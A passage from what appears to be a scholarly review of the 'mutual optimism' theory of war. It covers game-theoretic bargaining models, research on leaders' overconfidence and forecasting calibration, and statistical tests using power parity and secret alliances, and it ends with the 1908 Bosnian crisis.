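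Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only when there are two types of rival. Their example has three types, war costs each side 0.1, and the proposer assigns the moderate type a probability of one-third. In one case, it assigns the strongest type a probability of 0.30.

| Type of rival | Probability | Rival's chance of winning | Least the rival accepts | Proposer's value of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
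| Weak | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Very strong | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The proposer offers 0.15, which is worth 0.49 to it, compared with about 0.47 for offering 0.40 and 0.35 for the safe offer of 0.65. If the rival refuses, the proposer learns that the rival isn't weak, and the probability that the rival is the strongest type rises to 0.47. If the proposer could then make one more take-it-or-leave-it offer, 0.40 would be worth 0.39 to it and the safe offer still only 0.35, so it would gamble again, even though it had just learned that it had been too hopeful. The same happens whenever the strongest type's initial probability is below 0.4.

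A second refusal would show the proposer that it faces the strongest type, since only that type turns down 0.40. Slantchev and Tarar accept that some last refusal will always end the proposer's optimism. But they reply that the theory has to explain how governments lose their optimism, and that Fey and Ramsay skip this.

Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that results about trade apply to war. When two people trade by shaking hands, someone who holds out a hand reveals that she expects to gain, and the other person can draw back without losing anything. A trader in a strong position would like to hide it, but a strong government in a crisis wants its strength known. A weak government may hold out its hand as a bluff, so the other side learns much less from the gesture. Slantchev and Tarar therefore conclude that Aumann's theorem has no implications for mutual optimism. This conclusion is too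 strong, because although bluffing makes a rival's willingness to fight weaker evidence, a government that shares a common prior with its rival still has to update its beliefs on that evidence.

### When either side can start the war

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) dropped the assumption that both sides must consent to war. In this version, either government can start a war by attacking. If neither attacks, each gets half of the prize.

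Their main example is an untested weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each government is one of three types, all equally likely, and knows only its own. Type A can attack with the weapon. Type B can't, but has a good defence against it, such as gas masks. Type C has neither. The table gives the chance that the government in the row beats the one in the column, and what happens in equilibrium.

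| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attack) | 0.5, war | 0.3, war | 0.9, war | 17/30 |
| B (defence) | 0.7, war | 0.5, peace | 0.5, peace | 17/30 |
| C (neither) | 0.1, war | 0.5, peace | 0.5, peace | 11/30 |

War costs each side less than 1/15. Judging only by its own type, a government of type A or B expects more than half from war, since 17/30 minus 1/15 is one-half. Types A and B are therefore optimistic, and type C is pessimistic. If optimism alone determined whether the two sides fought, they would fight whenever both were type A or B, and never otherwise.

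In the only equilibrium, however, A attacks while B and C hold back. This is because a government's choice matters only if its rival holds back; if the rival attacks, there is a war either way. So a government considering an attack should assume that its rival has decided to hold back, and ask which types would do that. Fey and Ramsay compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder considers beforehand what winning would imply about that value.

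Type B is optimistic because it might meet an A, which it would beat seven times in ten. But an A will attack whatever B does, so B's choice matters only against the rivals that hold back, B and C. Against those it has only an even chance of winning, which isn't enough to make war worthwhile. The same reasoning improves type A's odds, because it wins against B and C with an average probability of 0.6.

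When B meets B there is peace, even though each side, based on its own information, preferred war to the even split. War does break out between A and C, even though C was pessimistic. Of the nine equally likely pairings, five end in war and four have mutual optimism, but only three have both.

Part of the mismatch comes from the fixed even split. After costs, a type A expects less than 0.57 from war and a type C less than 0.37, so both would prefer a division such as 0.6 to 0.4 over fighting, but C can't offer it. In the 2007 model a government could impose an unattractive settlement on its rival, and here a government can't improve an unattractive settlement, so neither model includes real bargaining.

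The second example has no optimists. Types A and B are now evenly matched, and both beat a type C with probability 0.65. An A or a B wins 0.55 of the time on average, and a C wins 0.40. If war costs each side between 0.05 and 0.15, every type prefers the even split to war. There is an equilibrium in which everyone holds back, but in another one A and B attack and only C holds back. If an A or a B expects every rival except a C to attack, its own choice matters only against a C, and there it does better by attacking. War breaks out in every pairing except C against C, so its probability is 8/9.

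This war can occur without optimism, but only if each side expects an attack. It leaves every type worse off than peace would. An A, for example, gets 0.55 minus the cost of war, which is less than the half it would get in peace. Two governments in this equilibrium would both gain by talking and agreeing to move to the peaceful one, so this example explains how wars start less well than the first.

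Fey and Ramsay then prove general results for games in which either side can attack. If any type of either government is optimistic, every equilibrium in which governments don't randomise carries some risk of war. If no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Whenever war occurs in equilibrium, it occurs in at least one case without mutual optimism. The proof resembles the earlier one. If war occurred only in cases of mutual optimism, both sides would expect to gain on average over those cases, which is again impossible.

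They illustrate this with graduate students who share an office. The light may often be on when two students are in, but either could have switched it on alone, so the presence of both does not explain the light. In the same way, they think one side's optimism explains more than the optimism of both.

The latest version, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019), keeps the examples and theorems but claims less for them. Fey and Ramsay call one side's optimism a more important marker for war than mutual optimism, and say that the link between mutual optimism and war in some historical cases "may be just coincidental". Even this weaker claim relies on a demanding definition of a cause. Icy roads cause many car crashes, though they are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. In the weapon example, war follows in three of the four pairings with mutual optimism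 and in two of the five without it.

### Adding bargaining

In the working paper *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) address the take-it-or-leave-it model. They first object to how Slantchev and Tarar define optimism. Under that definition, the rival is optimistic if it is strong, and the proposer is optimistic if it thinks a strong rival is unlikely enough to risk the low offer. War then happens exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay point out that this result is true by definition, because the proposer counts as optimistic exactly when it is willing to risk war.

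They also find that, once the proposer is optimistic enough to risk war, more optimism makes war less likely. In the last section's table, the risk of war fell from 70 per cent to 20 per cent as the proposer grew more confident that its rival was weak. This follows from the common prior, under which a proposer that thinks its rival is probably weak is usually right, though it looks odd for a theory in which optimism causes war. The risk rises with optimism only when the proposer's confidence is mistaken.

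Another objection is that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model is uncertain. Fey and Ramsay ask how a government can be optimistic if it knows its true chances. When they give the proposer a tiny probability of being slightly stronger or weaker than it appears, mutual optimism and war no longer match exactly, because a weak rival now sometimes refuses the offer and fights too. But the probability of this shrinks toward zero as the added uncertainty shrinks, so the match still nearly holds when one side is nearly certain.

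The gap is larger when both sides are uncertain. Suppose each government is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two governments of the same type have even chances, a strong one beats a weak one eight times in ten, and war costs each side 0.05 of the prize. A weak government then expects to win 35 per cent of the time and a strong one 65 per cent. When a weak proposer faces a strong rival, these expectations add up to exactly 1, so the costs of war leave room for a deal. They still fight, because the weak proposer could secure peace only by keeping a quarter of the prize or less. It can expect about 0.35 of the prize if it asks for a little over half in the hope that the rival is also weak.

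In another example, each government's strength is a number between 0 and 1, and the stronger side's advantage grows with the difference. War costs each side 0.1. In 49 of every 50 pairings, some division exists that both sides prefer to war, yet in Fey and Ramsay's solution about three-quarters of all pairings end in war. When the side proposing a division is stronger than its rival thinks, it tries to show this by demanding more. Slightly weaker proposers would copy any risk-free demand, so the demands have to be high enough to provoke refusals.

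In Fey and Ramsay's most extreme case, war remains possible even if the proposer would rather give up the whole prize than fight, as long as a small fraction of the rival's types would rather fight than surrender everything. This result depends heavily on the one-offer rule, because a proposer that averse to war would surely withdraw its demand after a refusal if it could. Fey and Ramsay had themselves argued in 2007 that wars of this kind depend largely on somewhat arbitrary rules about who may make offers and when. The later paper makes a good case that war doesn't require mutual optimism, but its most dramatic examples rely on a rule they had criticised.

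### How much of the dispute is about the definition

The two papers define the term differently and apply it to different moments. The table again uses the simplest offer model, in which the rival wins with probability 0.75 if strong and 0.25 if weak, and war costs each side 0.1. It shows the case where the rival is strong. The middle columns give the sum of what the two sides expect from war. If that sum is above 1, no division satisfies both.

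| Proposer's estimate that the rival is strong | Both optimistic by the definition of Slantchev and Tarar? | Sum of expectations before the offer | Sum after a refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | 1.20 | 0.80 | war |
| 0.5 | yes | 1.05 | 0.80 | war |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.95 | 0.80 | war |
| 0.8 | no | 0.90 | no refusal | peace |

In the first two rows, there is mutual optimism by either standard before the offer. In the third, both sides would prefer some division to war, but the proposer gambles on getting a better one. This war results from the risk-return trade-off, without mutual optimism in the strict sense, and happens only when the proposer's estimate is between 0.6 and about 0.71. In every row that ends in war, the refusal removes the disagreement, so no mutual optimism remains just before the war.

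With three types of rival, optimism can persist after a refused offer, even by the strict standard. Suppose the proposer in Slantchev and Tarar's example initially gives the strongest type a probability of only 0.05. After the rival refuses its first offer, the proposer raises that probability to 0.13 but still expects 0.37 from war. A rival of the strongest type expects 0.65 from war. The two values add up to 1.02, so no division would then satisfy both sides.

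Fey and Ramsay note that if two sides are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, some deal always exists that both prefer to fighting, because each knows its own costs and they agree about who would probably win. By the strict definition, therefore, wars that begin because one government misjudged another's resolve are not cases of mutual optimism.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, and the two sets of results are compatible. Fey and Ramsay have proved that if the two sides share a common prior, private information cannot produce a war that either side could still call off on acceptable terms. Slantchev and Tarar have shown that it can produce a war when a refusal may bring an attack. How often governments on the brink of war still have time to revise their offers is a question of fact, and the answer must vary from crisis to crisis.

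### Other reasons to want a war

All of these models depend on a government being able to infer something about its rival's strength from the rival's willingness to fight. Alexandre Debs, in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2022), points out that a government may want war for two reasons. It may have favorable intelligence about the balance of power, or it may have high resolve and be willing to fight even if it will probably lose. Its rival sees only that it wants to fight and can't tell which reason applies.

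A change to the dice game shows how this can keep both sides optimistic. Suppose everyone knows that one player in five loves the game enough to play on any roll. Alice, an ordinary player, has a 6, and Bob agrees to play. The probability that Bob is one of the enthusiasts is 60 per cent, because an enthusiast always agrees and an ordinary player agrees only with a 6. So Alice expects to win half the time and tie the other half, and she plays. If Bob is also an ordinary player with a 6, he has made the same calculation about her. Both then expect to profit from a game that is certain to be a tie, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

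For mutual optimism to cause war between rational governments, some of them must gain from fighting itself or be able to start the war without the other side's consent. Minding the losses less is not enough, because the 2007 theorem already allows the costs of war to differ between governments and to be secret. Debs writes of countries deciding to attack, which fits the case where one side can start the war alone.

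Debs also argues that a government can discount its rival's public predictions of a quick victory. Any government that wants war has a reason to make them, even if it doubts it will win, because they motivate its soldiers and protect its leader's honour better than admitting bad odds would. Debs applies the argument to July 1914, when, in his account, Russian officials doubted that they would win but still preferred war.

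### Starting from different beliefs

Two rational sides can also both be optimistic if we drop the assumption of a common prior, as Smith and Stam did in a 2004 article. Suppose that neither Alice nor Bob looks at the dice. Alice believes her die is weighted so that she wins two games in three, and Bob believes the same about his. Each knows what the other thinks and considers it wrong. Both want to play, and neither learns anything from the other's agreement, because each already knew that the other expected to win. Two armies that trust opposite doctrines are in the same position.

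Fey and Ramsay accept that war can follow if the two sides start from different beliefs. They prove that any game in which rational players start from such beliefs is equivalent to one in which the players have a common prior but process their information badly, and vice versa. They call the choice between the two largely a matter of taste, but prefer faulty processing because it at least gives a source for the disagreement. Different starting beliefs can represent almost anything, including a doctrine, a national myth or a lesson drawn from the last war.

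The equivalence also limits what different beliefs can explain. In the 2007 model, mutual optimism does not cause war between leaders whose only error is ignoring bad news, or between governments whose starting beliefs differ in an equivalent way. If mutual optimism causes wars that either side could still have prevented, then at least one government must be making a worse error in judging the evidence, or the two must disagree in a way that no shared evidence has yet resolved.

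## Are the people who decide on war overconfident?

Bargaining with private information can lead careful governments to war, but Blainey thought that most governments were too optimistic. If he was right, the people who decide on war repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Historians have looked for this mistake in what leaders said before past wars. More recently, researchers have asked serving officials questions and scored their answers.

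### What leaders said before past wars

Stephen Van Evera makes the broadest historical claim in *Causes of War* (1999), which surveys thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Gulf War of 1991, and finds "at least some false optimism about relative power" before every major war from 1740 onwards. His evidence is mostly confident predictions that turned out wrong. In 1792, for example, revolutionary France and its monarchist enemies each expected the other to collapse, and shortly before the Second World War Poland's vice-minister for war called Germany's armed forces "one big bluff".

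Van Evera argues that false optimism leads the eventual losers into wars they would have avoided had they foreseen defeat. He argues that it also makes governments reckless in crises, because they mistake the threats of rivals they think weak for bluffs. He counts underestimating a war's losses as false optimism too, since even the winners would have avoided many wars had they known the losses in advance. He allows that a government expecting defeat may still fight to save its honour or to redirect public anger towards foreigners, but he considers such cases rare and calls false optimism "nearly necessary" for war.

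A list like this cannot establish the claim, even if every quotation on it is accurate. "At least some" false optimism is a weak standard, because any large government probably includes an officer who expects an easy victory. A lost war also does not prove that the forecast was bad. A general who gives his side a 70 per cent chance and loses may still have judged the odds correctly, and one battle is not enough to tell.

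The list also consists entirely of wars, so it cannot show whether leaders are any less optimistic when peace holds. Van Evera admits that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime. He relies on a general reading of history, in which the usual peacetime error is to overrate the opponent, as in Britain's three naval panics between 1847 and 1861 and the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He tests three of his book's five hypotheses with case studies, but not the one about false optimism. He also rejects the rule that testing a theory of war requires cases of peace, and says his case studies break it.

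Another difficulty is that some of the quotations date from after the decision to fight. In August 1914, when Germany was already at war, the Kaiser promised his departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. *Crossing the Rubicon*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, argues that policymakers' frame of mind changes when they move from making a choice to carrying it out, and that this change causes overconfidence. If so, some of the optimism on the eve of war results from the decision instead of causing it. Debs also points out that any government set on war has reason to predict a quick victory in public, which is another reason to discount what leaders said to crowds and soldiers.

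### Positive illusions

In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that false optimism, which he calls overconfidence, comes from human nature. Psychologists have found that most mentally healthy people overrate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from harm, errors they call positive illusions. Johnson thinks leaders share these illusions.

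*Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a computer simulation of competing states to suggest why evolution may not have removed overconfidence, even though it leads to lost wars. Overconfident states came to outnumber both unbiased and underconfident ones. They attempted conquest more often and so gathered more resources, and they ganged up on weak states, which then had to split their defences. When states attacked only if they thought themselves far stronger, the unbiased ones also passed up many fights they would have won. The simulation shows that overconfidence can be an advantage under certain rules of conquest, but it doesn't show whether past wars followed such rules. The result also fits poorly with the idea that optimists fight wars they should have avoided.

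A trait that everyone shares cannot by itself explain why a government fights in one year and keeps the peace in another. Johnson accepts that overconfidence varies. In his commentary *The War Puzzle Revisited* (RSIS, 2023), he pairs it with a "negativity bias", the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. He argues that states overrate themselves and exaggerate the threats around them, which is dangerous because it gives them more enemies and too much faith in their ability to beat them.

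This pairing fits Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which Johnson uses as his example, but it makes the theory harder to test. The odds of winning depend on relative strength, so a government that overrates both its own army and the enemy's could estimate those odds too high, too low or about right. Johnson could reply that states exaggerate their rivals' hostility more than their rivals' strength, but in the missile gap the exaggeration was about strength. He also notes that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. They had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so part of the mistake must have come from something other than Russia's bias in its own favor.

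### Testing officials

Judging forecasters fairly takes many forecasts from the same kind of people. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) uses by far the largest public collection from national security officials. It contains 63,130 judgments, which he gathered between 2015 and 2023 from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or Norway's Defence Intelligence School. Officers promoted to colonel normally have to study at a college of this kind. About three-quarters of the participants were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90 per cent of students took part.

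In each survey, officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A small share were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Of the statements that officials rated at 90 per cent, Friedman found that 58 per cent were true. If the officials had been well calibrated, 90 per cent would have been true.

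The officials did no better than members of the public. The table shows the share of statements that proved true at two levels of confidence. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. The last column covers 775 people who took one of the surveys given to the officials on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Probability given | Officials | Good Judgment Project | Mechanical Turk |
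|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% true | 75% true | 55% true |
| 95% | 62% true | 85% true | 55% true |

The Good Judgment volunteers answered different questions, so only the comparison with Mechanical Turk respondents is direct. Even when the officials gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Lower is better. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. Statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Ninety-six per cent would have improved their scores by being less certain in every judgment.

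Surveys can produce overconfidence by asking unusually hard or misleading questions, and nobody can say what a representative question about world politics would be. Friedman partly answers this objection by using more than 250 questions, nearly every subset of which gave similar results. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and so were men and women, soldiers and civilians, Americans and others. Using words instead of numbers made little difference, since statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. Officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than on questions of fact, though Friedman cautions that the forecasts may have been harder.

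### Two minutes of training

To see whether the bias could be reduced, Friedman randomly chose 689 participants to read a short briefing before the survey. It told them that earlier classes had been overconfident, showed them a graph of the error and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Participants spent an average of two minutes on it. Their Brier score averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read the briefing, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the gain to greater caution.

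This improvement takes little effort, but it is only partial. The trained group still did worse than a person who answers 50 per cent every time, and since each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Other attempts to correct biases have had mixed results. Renshon studied leaders' biases with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Harvard Magazine*'s *Willing to War*, he describes a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which people who learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better. In another experiment, people who learned about the habit of blaming others' behaviour on their character showed more of it afterwards.

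### A leaning towards "yes"

In a second experiment, Friedman gave officials one of two opposite versions of a question. Half might estimate the chance that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, or slightly less because a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of them. People apparently find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they tend to agree with the statement they are given.

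This result bears more directly on mutual optimism than the calibration figures do. Suppose two general staffs have the same information and no partiality for their own armies, but each is asked "Will we win?" If their answers lean towards "yes" as much as the officials' did, their estimated chances of victory add up to 1.10. If war costs each side 0.05, their expectations after costs add up to 1.00, and the bias has used up the whole bargaining range. This is only an illustration, since a staff officer planning a war thinks for longer than a student filling in a survey. A simple precaution might be to ask also how likely the plan is to fail. Friedman similarly advises analysts to weigh several hypotheses at once. In 2002, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets.

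### Overconfidence is not the same as favouring one's own side

Friedman measured overconfidence in the general sense of being too certain of one's judgments. An official who is wrongly certain that his own country will lose is also overconfident in this sense. General overconfidence is therefore not enough by itself to produce mutual optimism.

Overconfidence widens a disagreement that private information or partiality has already started. Friedman found that statements rated at 80 per cent were true 55 per cent of the time. Suppose the staffs of two governments, A and B, are overconfident to this degree but impartial, and share evidence that gives A a 55 per cent chance of victory. Both staffs put A's chance at 80 per cent and B's at 20 per cent. They are wrong about the odds, but they agree, so a deal is available. Now suppose instead that each government has private evidence that justifies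 a 55 per cent estimate of its own victory. Each puts its own chance at 80 per cent. Their estimates add up to 160 per cent when 110 per cent was justified, and no deal exists unless war costs the two sides together at least 60 per cent of the prize.

Johnson's theory requires people to be biased in their own favor. Johnson and colleagues measured this bias in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the experiment closest to the decision to attack. Volunteers played the leaders of rival countries and predicted beforehand how well they would do. They generally overestimated their performance, and those with higher expectations were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Men had higher expectations than women and were more aggressive. Testosterone was correlated with expectations across the whole group but not within either sex, so the experiment could not separate its influence from that of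 other differences between men and women.

Johnson's theory predicts the link between expectations and attacks, but the experiment does not prove that one caused the other. The players brought their own expectations to the game, and someone who already means to attack may expect to do well for that reason. Players also lose nothing real by attacking.

Defence ministries can be partial too. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, criticised "a tendency to focus on the most positive interpretation of events" throughout the country's involvement in Iraq. According to *War on the Rocks*, an online journal about defence, the inquiry praised the armed forces' can-do attitude but thought it had led many leaders to ignore bad news they received from the ranks.

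### Intelligence agencies and the people at the top

Friedman's participants answered quickly and alone, and he presents the results as a measure of their intuitions. War plans go through staffs, committees and intelligence agencies, which could correct individual errors or add to them. The data exclude states that send nobody to the four colleges, such as China, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese officers share the bias. Most participants were also in mid-career, while presidents and prime ministers decide on war.

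Records of intelligence agencies suggest that institutions affect how overconfident people are. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who scored 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident. When the analysts called an event likely, it happened more often than their estimates implied. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates. The early ones were quite overconfident, but the later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

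Friedman suggests that the Canadian analysts' agency may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence. That is plausible, since analysts who answer for their mistakes have reason to hedge, but no experiment has compared the same people inside and outside an agency. Group discussion does not reliably reduce errors. Some researchers find that it does when members hold different views, while others find that it makes like-minded groups more extreme.

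Good forecasts also help only if leaders use them, and a government with a cautious intelligence service can still go to war on its leader's hunch. Friedman notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic study of the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

### The strategist's curse

Leaders may be too optimistic even when their advisers are unbiased. *The Strategist's Curse* (Dan Altman, 2015) explains why. A leader who considers several war plans naturally picks the one that looks best, and a plan may look best partly because the planners happened to overestimate it. The leader therefore tends to choose a plan whose estimate is too favourable. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way.

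Suppose a leader is choosing among plans that each have a true 40 per cent chance of success. The staff's estimates are right on average but contain random errors that follow a bell curve. The table shows the chance of success that the leader would, on average, assign to the best-looking plan.

| Number of plans | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
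| 3 | 44% | 48% |
| 5 | 46% | 52% |
| 10 | 48% | 55% |

A leader who picks the best-looking of ten roughly estimated plans thinks victory more likely than not, even though no adviser was biased. The error grows with the number of plans, so diligent planning can make a leader more optimistic without making victory any likelier. Both sides can make this error at once. If each has an even chance and picks the best-looking of five plans, with typical errors of 10 points, each will put its chances at about 62 per cent. A deal acceptable to both would then exist only if war cost them together nearly a quarter of the prize.

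A leader who understood the problem could correct for it by lowering the chosen plan's estimated chance of success towards the usual success rate of such plans, and lowering it further when the estimates were rough. The curse therefore depends on a mistake in reasoning, though a much less obvious one than vanity or contempt for the enemy. Choosing the best-looking plan is still sensible when plans differ in quality, but the leader is wrong to accept its estimate without this correction.

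The choice of whether to fight works in a similar way. Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of winning each of many disputes, estimates its chances with typical errors of 10 percentage points, and attacks only when its estimate reaches 60 per cent. It would attack in about one dispute in six, with an average estimate of about 65 per cent. In the other disputes, its estimates would average about 47 per cent. Although its estimates would be unbiased overall, a historian would find false optimism before its wars and slight pessimism in its years of peace, which is the pattern Van Evera reports.

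To tell the curse from positive illusions, a researcher would need the estimates for the plans that leaders rejected. If leaders suffer only from the curse, those estimates should be slightly too low on average, whereas positive illusions should make the rejected plans look too good as well. But officials rarely put explicit probabilities on such judgments, and governments often classify the most important ones.

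## Is war more likely when rivals overestimate their chances?

Optimism causes wars only if governments that overrate their chances fight more often than governments that judge them correctly. Testing this requires knowing what both sides believed before many crises, including those that ended peacefully. Governments rarely leave such a record, so the few statistical tests of Blainey's thesis use indirect measures of belief, such as equal strength or secret treaties.

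### Why a list of wars is not enough

Suppose a historian studies 100 crises, of which 20 ended in war, and finds that both governments were optimistic before 18 of those wars. Whether this is evidence that mutual optimism makes war more likely depends on how common it was in the 80 crises that ended peacefully. If both governments were optimistic in 72 of them, war followed in 18 of the 90 crises with mutual optimism and in 2 of the 10 others. The rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so optimism made no difference. If both were optimistic in only 16 of the peaceful crises, war followed in 18 of the 34 crises with mutual optimism (53 per cent) and in 2 of the 66 others (3 per cent). Case studies that start from wars, including Van Evera's thirty, leave out the peaceful crises needed for this comparison.

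It is hard to find out how often rivals overestimated their chances but did not fight. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, points out that archives usually hold much less on crises that passed without a war. Even for the best-documented war, historians still disagree after nearly a century of research about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. Scholars who lack direct evidence tend to infer that a government was confident because it attacked, and too confident because it lost. Because this method infers overconfidence from the war itself, it can never show that the theory is wrong.

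In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that if researchers can observe a fact about two states' strength, the states usually can too, and will already have allowed for it in their bargaining. On this view, facts that were public at the time should not help researchers distinguish the crises that became wars from those that did not. Researchers would need to know something the rivals did not.

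Laboratory experiments avoid the problem, because an experimenter can set the players' information or ask them what they believe. But the stakes are small, and bargaining models give very different results when their rules change slightly, so Lindsey doubts that experimental findings apply to governments.

### Equal strength as a stand-in for uncertainty

One solution is to study situations in which governments are likely to disagree, without measuring whether they did. Reed (2003, *Information, Power, and War*) argues that gaps in information are greatest when two states are about equally strong, and finds that this makes militarised conflict between them more likely.

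Equality might matter because the same error in judging a rival's strength leaves more room for disagreement between equals. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and it may misjudge its rival's strength by up to 20 per cent in either direction. If the two are equally strong, its estimate of its own chance could fall anywhere between 45 and 56 per cent. If it is ten times as strong, the estimate stays between 89 and 93 per cent.

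Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) examines 104 wars between states and finds that those between more equal opponents last longer. This fits the view that fighting settles a disagreement about strength, since a larger disagreement should take longer to settle. But evenly matched armies also take longer to defeat each other for ordinary military reasons, and the length of a war is only indirect evidence of why it began.

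Equality of power is a flawed measure of mutual optimism because it can coincide with other causes of war. Two states often become equal because one is overtaking the other, and the declining state may then want a preventive war even if both agree about the odds. Equality also doesn't show that the two governments disagree, since both may put their chances of winning at one-half.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, call equal strength and similar indicators of uncertainty "imprecise and theoretically inappropriate". Other states may join a war between two countries, so their measure covers every state that might plausibly take part and gives more weight to the powerful ones. Uncertainty is highest when several states have about the same power, because any of them could tip the balance. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017)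 reports that, in their estimates, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent as uncertainty in the international system rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Within regions, the effect is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Reed finds that uncertainty leads to conflict, while Bas and Schub find that it promotes caution. Bas and Schub also disagree with Blainey, who believed that preponderance makes peace more likely, because they expect a state that is sure of victory to be more willing to attack. In their estimates, the same rise in uncertainty cuts the expected number of new conflicts a year by more than 90 per cent, from about 11 to less than 1, but cuts the probability of conflict by only 38 per cent, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the statistical model. Because a measure of the whole international system changes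 slowly, it may also pick up other slow changes in world politics.

Even if Bas and Schub are right, their result does not count against mutual optimism as a cause of war. They measure uncertainty about how a war would turn out, which both governments may recognise and which gives both a reason to hold back. Mutually optimistic governments expect incompatible results, and each can be quite sure of its own forecast.

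Schub's *Are You Certain?* uses declassified documents from Cold War crises to measure how certain American leaders and advisers were about their opponents' military strength. He argues that certainty promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when officials treat their information as more precise than it is. They are most likely to make this mistake when the officials who handle diplomacy take no part in the estimates, or when the leader has never been in combat. This approach comes much closer to measuring beliefs than any comparison of armies does. However, the documents cover only one side of each crisis, and certainty, like the overconfidence that Friedman measured, is not necessarily optimism about one's own side.

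### Secret alliances

Secret alliances that later came to light can give researchers the advantage that Gartzke's argument requires, because they show that one side in a dispute had help its rival could not have taken into account. In a second 2016 study, Bas and Schub used this evidence from 36 secret alliances between 1815 and 1956.

*When the Unknown Creates False Optimism* (*Chicago Policy Review*, 2017) describes a score for each pair of states that adds together the two sides' estimated chances of victory. The score measures strength with a standard index of national capabilities, which combines population, industry and military resources. Each state's estimate compares the combined strength of the state and its public and secret allies, excluding any it shares with its rival, with that of the rival, the rival's public allies and a guess at the rival's hidden support.

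In a simplified example of what the score measures, A and B each have a strength of 10, and A has a secret ally with a strength of 5. A estimates its chance of winning at 15 out of 25, or 0.60. B doesn't know about the ally and estimates its own chance at 10 out of 20, or 0.50. The two estimates add up to 1.10.

Controlling for the two states' relative power, proximity, types of government and existing alliances, Bas and Schub found that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent. In a graded version, raising the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent. The sum can presumably fall below 1 because each side also allows for hidden allies that its rival may not have.

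In this study, "conflict" means a new militarised dispute, which can involve threats or displays of force as well as fighting. Most such disputes never become wars, so the study shows at most that hidden allies make crises more common. It cannot show that they make a crisis more likely to end in war, which is the step that Gartzke considers unpredictable and that Blainey wanted to explain.

These estimates suggest a moderate effect. The larger one is a relative rise of about 60 per cent, but this adds only 1.6 percentage points to the risk. It implies that about five in eight disputes between pairs with a hidden ally would have happened anyway. In the graded version the rise is about a fifth. Distance and motive have much more influence on who fights whom, since, as Gartzke notes, most countries seldom or never fight one another. And 36 secret alliances in 141 years cannot account for a large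 share of the world's disputes, although they may represent a wider class of secrets that were not recorded in treaties.

Doubts about allies can also arise without secret treaties. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that when domestic politics makes it hard to predict what third countries will do, leaders are more likely to form inconsistent estimates of their rivals' strength and resolve, and therefore to fight.

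#### The Bosnian crisis

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with a crisis that began on 5 October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina. It had administered them since 1878, but they still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia objected strongly and looked to Russia for support. In Bas and Schub's account, Serbia expected to face only Austria-Hungary, because it did not know about Austria-Hungary's secret alliance with Germany. The two sides' different expectations about Germany made the crisis worse.

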